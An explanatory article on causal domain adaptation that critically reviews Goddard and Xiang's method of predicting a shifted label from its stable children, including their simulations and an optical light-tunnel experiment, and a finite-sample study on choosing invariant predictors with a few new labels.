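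The method assumes that the child's equation stays the same. Suppose the probability in the test data is still 0.25, but the child's mechanism has drifted up by 1. The test average is then 2.5, and the formula gives 0.75. An average above 3 or below 1 would reveal the drift by giving an impossible probability, but an average of 2.5 could also come from a real rise in the probability of label 1. The error in the probability is the drift divided by $g_1 - g_2$, so even a small drift can cause a large error when the child responds only weakly to the label. With means of 3 and 2.8, a drift of 0.1 moves the estimate by 0.5.

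Relying on the child's mechanism can still be safer than relying on the outcome's. For example, a blood test may well react to lactate in the same way in every hospital, even though the hospitals treat their patients very differently.

With $L$ labels, the method needs $L-1$ stable children, and their label-specific means must differ enough that the resulting system of equations has a unique solution. The set $x$ must not contain effects of $Y$. A hidden confounder may influence both $x$ and $Y$, and its distribution may shift, as long as it does not act directly on the children. For example, severity could affect the dose and lactate, but it could affect the marker only through lactate.

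Because $x$ excludes effects of $Y$, the prediction uses the marker's average at $x$ but ignores the individual patient's reading. In the example with means 3 and 1, everyone at $x$ gets a probability of 0.25. If the marker were normally distributed around those means with variance 1, a reading of 3 would raise that patient's probability to 0.71. Using the reading would require the marker's whole distribution given the label to stay fixed, not just its mean.

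### Choosing the variables

An analyst seldom knows which variables are stable children, so Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries every combination of children and $x$. It scores each one by its estimated error in the test data, plus a penalty if the children's average residuals differ between training environments.

The estimated test error is one minus the average probability that the classifier gives to its predictions. In the example, the classifier predicts label 2 with probability 0.75, so its estimated error is 25 per cent, which matches the true error. After the drift it predicts label 1 with the same probability, so the estimate is still 25 per cent, but the true error is 75 per cent. The penalty does not help, because it compares only the training environments.

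Goddard and Xiang also prove an upper bound on the test error. The bound contains a term for the change in the children's label-specific means between training and test, and calculating that term requires test labels.

### Simulated data

In the simulations, $Y$ had between one and five causes. The averages of these causes and their coefficients in $Y$'s equation were all positive in training and negative in the test environment. The equations for $Y$'s children stayed the same. With two labels and one child, both the linear and the neural-network version of the new method averaged about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 45 per cent for an ordinary neural network and about 50 per cent for stabilised regression, which uses only sets of predictors whose relation to $Y$ is stable. Stabilised regression rarely found such a set, as one would expect after an intervention on $Y$. When it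 found none, its predictions were guesses.

The gap is large, but the settings probably exaggerate it. If the labels follow the logistic model of the paper's motivating example, the products of causes and coefficients are mostly positive in both training and test. On average, more than 90 per cent of test cases then have the same label, so a constant guess, which the comparison does not include, would come close to the new method's score. A model that has learned positive coefficients would predict the opposite label for most of these cases, which would explain why logistic regression did so badly.

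The new method also beat the others when there were as many children as labels, up to six of each. When there was only one child, the equations did not determine the probabilities, so Goddard and Xiang assumed a multinomial logistic model for them. The method still did best, but its accuracy fell.

### The optical experiment

The light tunnel is a tabletop device in which a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two polarising filters onto light sensors. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) presents it, along with a wind tunnel, as a physical test bed for methods of this kind. In one task, models predicted a sensor reading from the other variables, and some lost accuracy, as expected from causal invariance.

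Goddard and Xiang instead predict a cause, the brightness of the green light, which they divide into three levels. The predictors include visible and infrared readings, the filter angles, the brightness of small LEDs beside the sensors, and the current the lamp draws. The three environments restrict the green light to a low, medium or high range. This intervenes directly on $Y$ without changing the physics of the sensors.

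Each environment has 1,000 samples. Goddard and Xiang used two environments for training and the third, without labels, for testing. For each choice of test environment, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times on random subsamples of 750. The neural-network version of their method did best in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most about 50 per cent accuracy when the test environment was the low or high range, and 25 per cent when it was the medium one. Random guessing among three levels would score 33 per cent. Stabilised regression also did poorly. Goddard and Xiang show the new method's accuracies only in a plot, so its lead is hard to state precisely.

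They also do not say how the three levels are spread over the three environments, which affects what the result means. If each environment contained only one level, the level in the test data would be absent from training, and the standard classifiers would score zero. The classifiers scored well above zero, so the levels and the ranges must overlap.

Overlap creates a different problem. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 3 and the middle level covers 1 to 2. The average brightness within the middle level is 1.25 in an environment restricted to values below 1.5, and 1.75 in one restricted to values above 1.5. A sensor that responds to brightness the same way in both environments then has a different mean reading in each for the same label, which violates the method's central assumption. If the method really did well under these conditions, it tolerates some violation of that assumption. Goddard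 and Xiang name approximate invariance as a direction for future work.

Brightness also has no causes inside the tunnel, because the experimenters set it. If they chose the filter angles and the other LEDs independently, those settings carry no information about the brightness of the green light. The theory allows only variables like these in $x$, and the combinations that the algorithm ranked highly often did consist of true children and the children's other causes. A classifier that uses only these settings can learn how common each brightness level is in the test data, but it does best by predicting the same level for every measurement. It could easily beat a classifier trained on the wrong mix of levels, but this would mainly be evidence for label shift correction, and only weak evidence that the method can recover a changed relation between $Y$ and its causes.

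The standard classifiers' poor scores are puzzling. *The Causal Chambers* describes strong linear effects of the lamp's settings on the sensor readings and the current, so a rule that infers the settings from these measurements should be accurate in any range that the training data cover. The scores may be poor because the levels most common in the test environment were rare in training.

### Adding a few labelled cases

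A few outcomes from the new environment can reveal a drift that does not show in unlabelled data. In the example where the child drifts, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 when the true value is 0.25. Among 20 labelled patients at that $x$, the formula predicts an average of 15 with label 1, but the true average is 5. Fewer than 2 per cent of such samples would contain ten or more patients with label 1.

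In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many labels an analyst needs from a new environment in linear regression. The analyst has $n$ labelled cases from that environment and several candidate rules from the training environments, each using a different set of predictors that might be invariant. Fitting all $d$ coefficients on the new data adds an error of order $d/n$. Choosing among $K$ candidates adds only about $(\log K)/n$, provided the best candidate is clearly better than the others. With 100 predictors and 16 candidates, the second error is about 1/36 of the first, ignoring constants. If two candidates' errors differ by less than about $1/n$, no procedure can reliably choose the better one.

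A large change in $Y$'s equation can make every candidate predict poorly, so their procedure also includes a safeguard. It first fits a model to half of the new labelled data and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the model fitted to the new data. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates and gradually discard the worse ones.
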